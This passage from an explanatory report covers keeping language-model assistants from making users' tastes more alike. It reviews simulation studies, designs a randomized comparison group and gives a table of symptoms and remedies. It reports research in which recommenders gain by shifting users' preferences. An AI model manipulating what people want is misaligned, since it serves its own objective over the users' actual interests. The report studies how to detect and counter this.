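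Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users so that a recommender would gain by changing their tastes. The users all started with similar tastes, so the simulation doesn't show whether the penalty would protect users with minority tastes. The method also needs an assumed rule for how tastes produce choices, and a wrong rule could make ordinary position effects look like changes in taste. The researchers warn against a penalty so strong that it keeps tastes fixed. Like Krauth and colleagues, they tested their method on simulated recommenders, so its effect on language-model assistants is unknown.

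### Keeping a comparison group

To test whether a remedy is working, the team can randomly assign some new users to an assistant whose personal estimates come only from their first-session choices, explicit instructions and randomized comparisons. Everyone else gets the usual model, which also learns from ordinary logs. Both models should train on the same amount of data, as in Mahajan and colleagues' experiment, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of more data.

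Dividing users isn't enough if the groups still share something that the remedy changes. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, had this problem on a large short-video platform. When exploration helped a new video find an audience, the video became popular in the control group too, which hid the benefit. They solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users. Exploration then produced a 119% increase in the number of videos that received more than 100 positive reactions within a week. Groups of assistant users share the population prior, and often the base model, so each group needs its own copy of anything the team retrains during the test.

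In both groups, the team should use the same kind of randomized comparison to measure the spread between users' average choices, the variety within each user's choices, and the results for unusual users, whom it identifies from their first-session choices. If users drift as fast as in the earlier example and the team measures each person as precisely, detecting two months' fall in spread with 80% probability would take about 4,300 users per group. The comparison group may get worse answers because its model ignores so much data, so the team should decide in advance how much worse it will let them get.

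### Which remedy to try first

| Symptom | First remedy |
|---|---|
| Errors on unusual users shrink as their data grow, but slowly | Ask more varied comparisons in the first week, then test a weaker or multi-group prior |
| A specialist model predicts unusual users well, but the main model does not | Add shared features, or train with specialists as PAFO does |
| Removing the personal term changes nothing, and no specialist does better | Offer explicit style settings instead of tuning the model |
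| The prior's variance falls with each update, but newcomers' first choices stay as varied as before | Estimate the prior from first choices only |
| The log contains no comparisons with the unusual style | Write drafts that differ on purpose and randomize which ones appear |
| Raw and exposure-balanced shares differ | Weight the old data and randomize the order from now on |
| Ruth returns to terse answers as soon as personalization pauses | Stop counting accepted answers as preferences, and make her request permanent |
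| She returns slowly, or only after seeing terse answers again | Keep showing her both styles, and ask her what she wants |
| Unusual users leave more often than others | Give more weight to the users with the highest error |
| A copy trained on randomized choices makes users just as alike | Look for the cause in the base model or shared features, not in feedback |
| Users grow more alike at the same rate without the assistant | Leave the assistant alone |

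A target for the diversity of an assistant's answers should always come with a second measure, how closely the style each user gets follows the style she picks in randomized comparisons. Without it, a team under pressure to show results could meet the target with answers that differ between users but don't suit them. In the one-dimensional model, where tastes have a variance of 1, giving everyone the average answer produces an average squared error of 1. Giving each user a position drawn at random from the same bell curve as the tastes makes the answers as varied as the tastes, but it raises the average squared error to 2 because the answers are unrelated to what each person wants.
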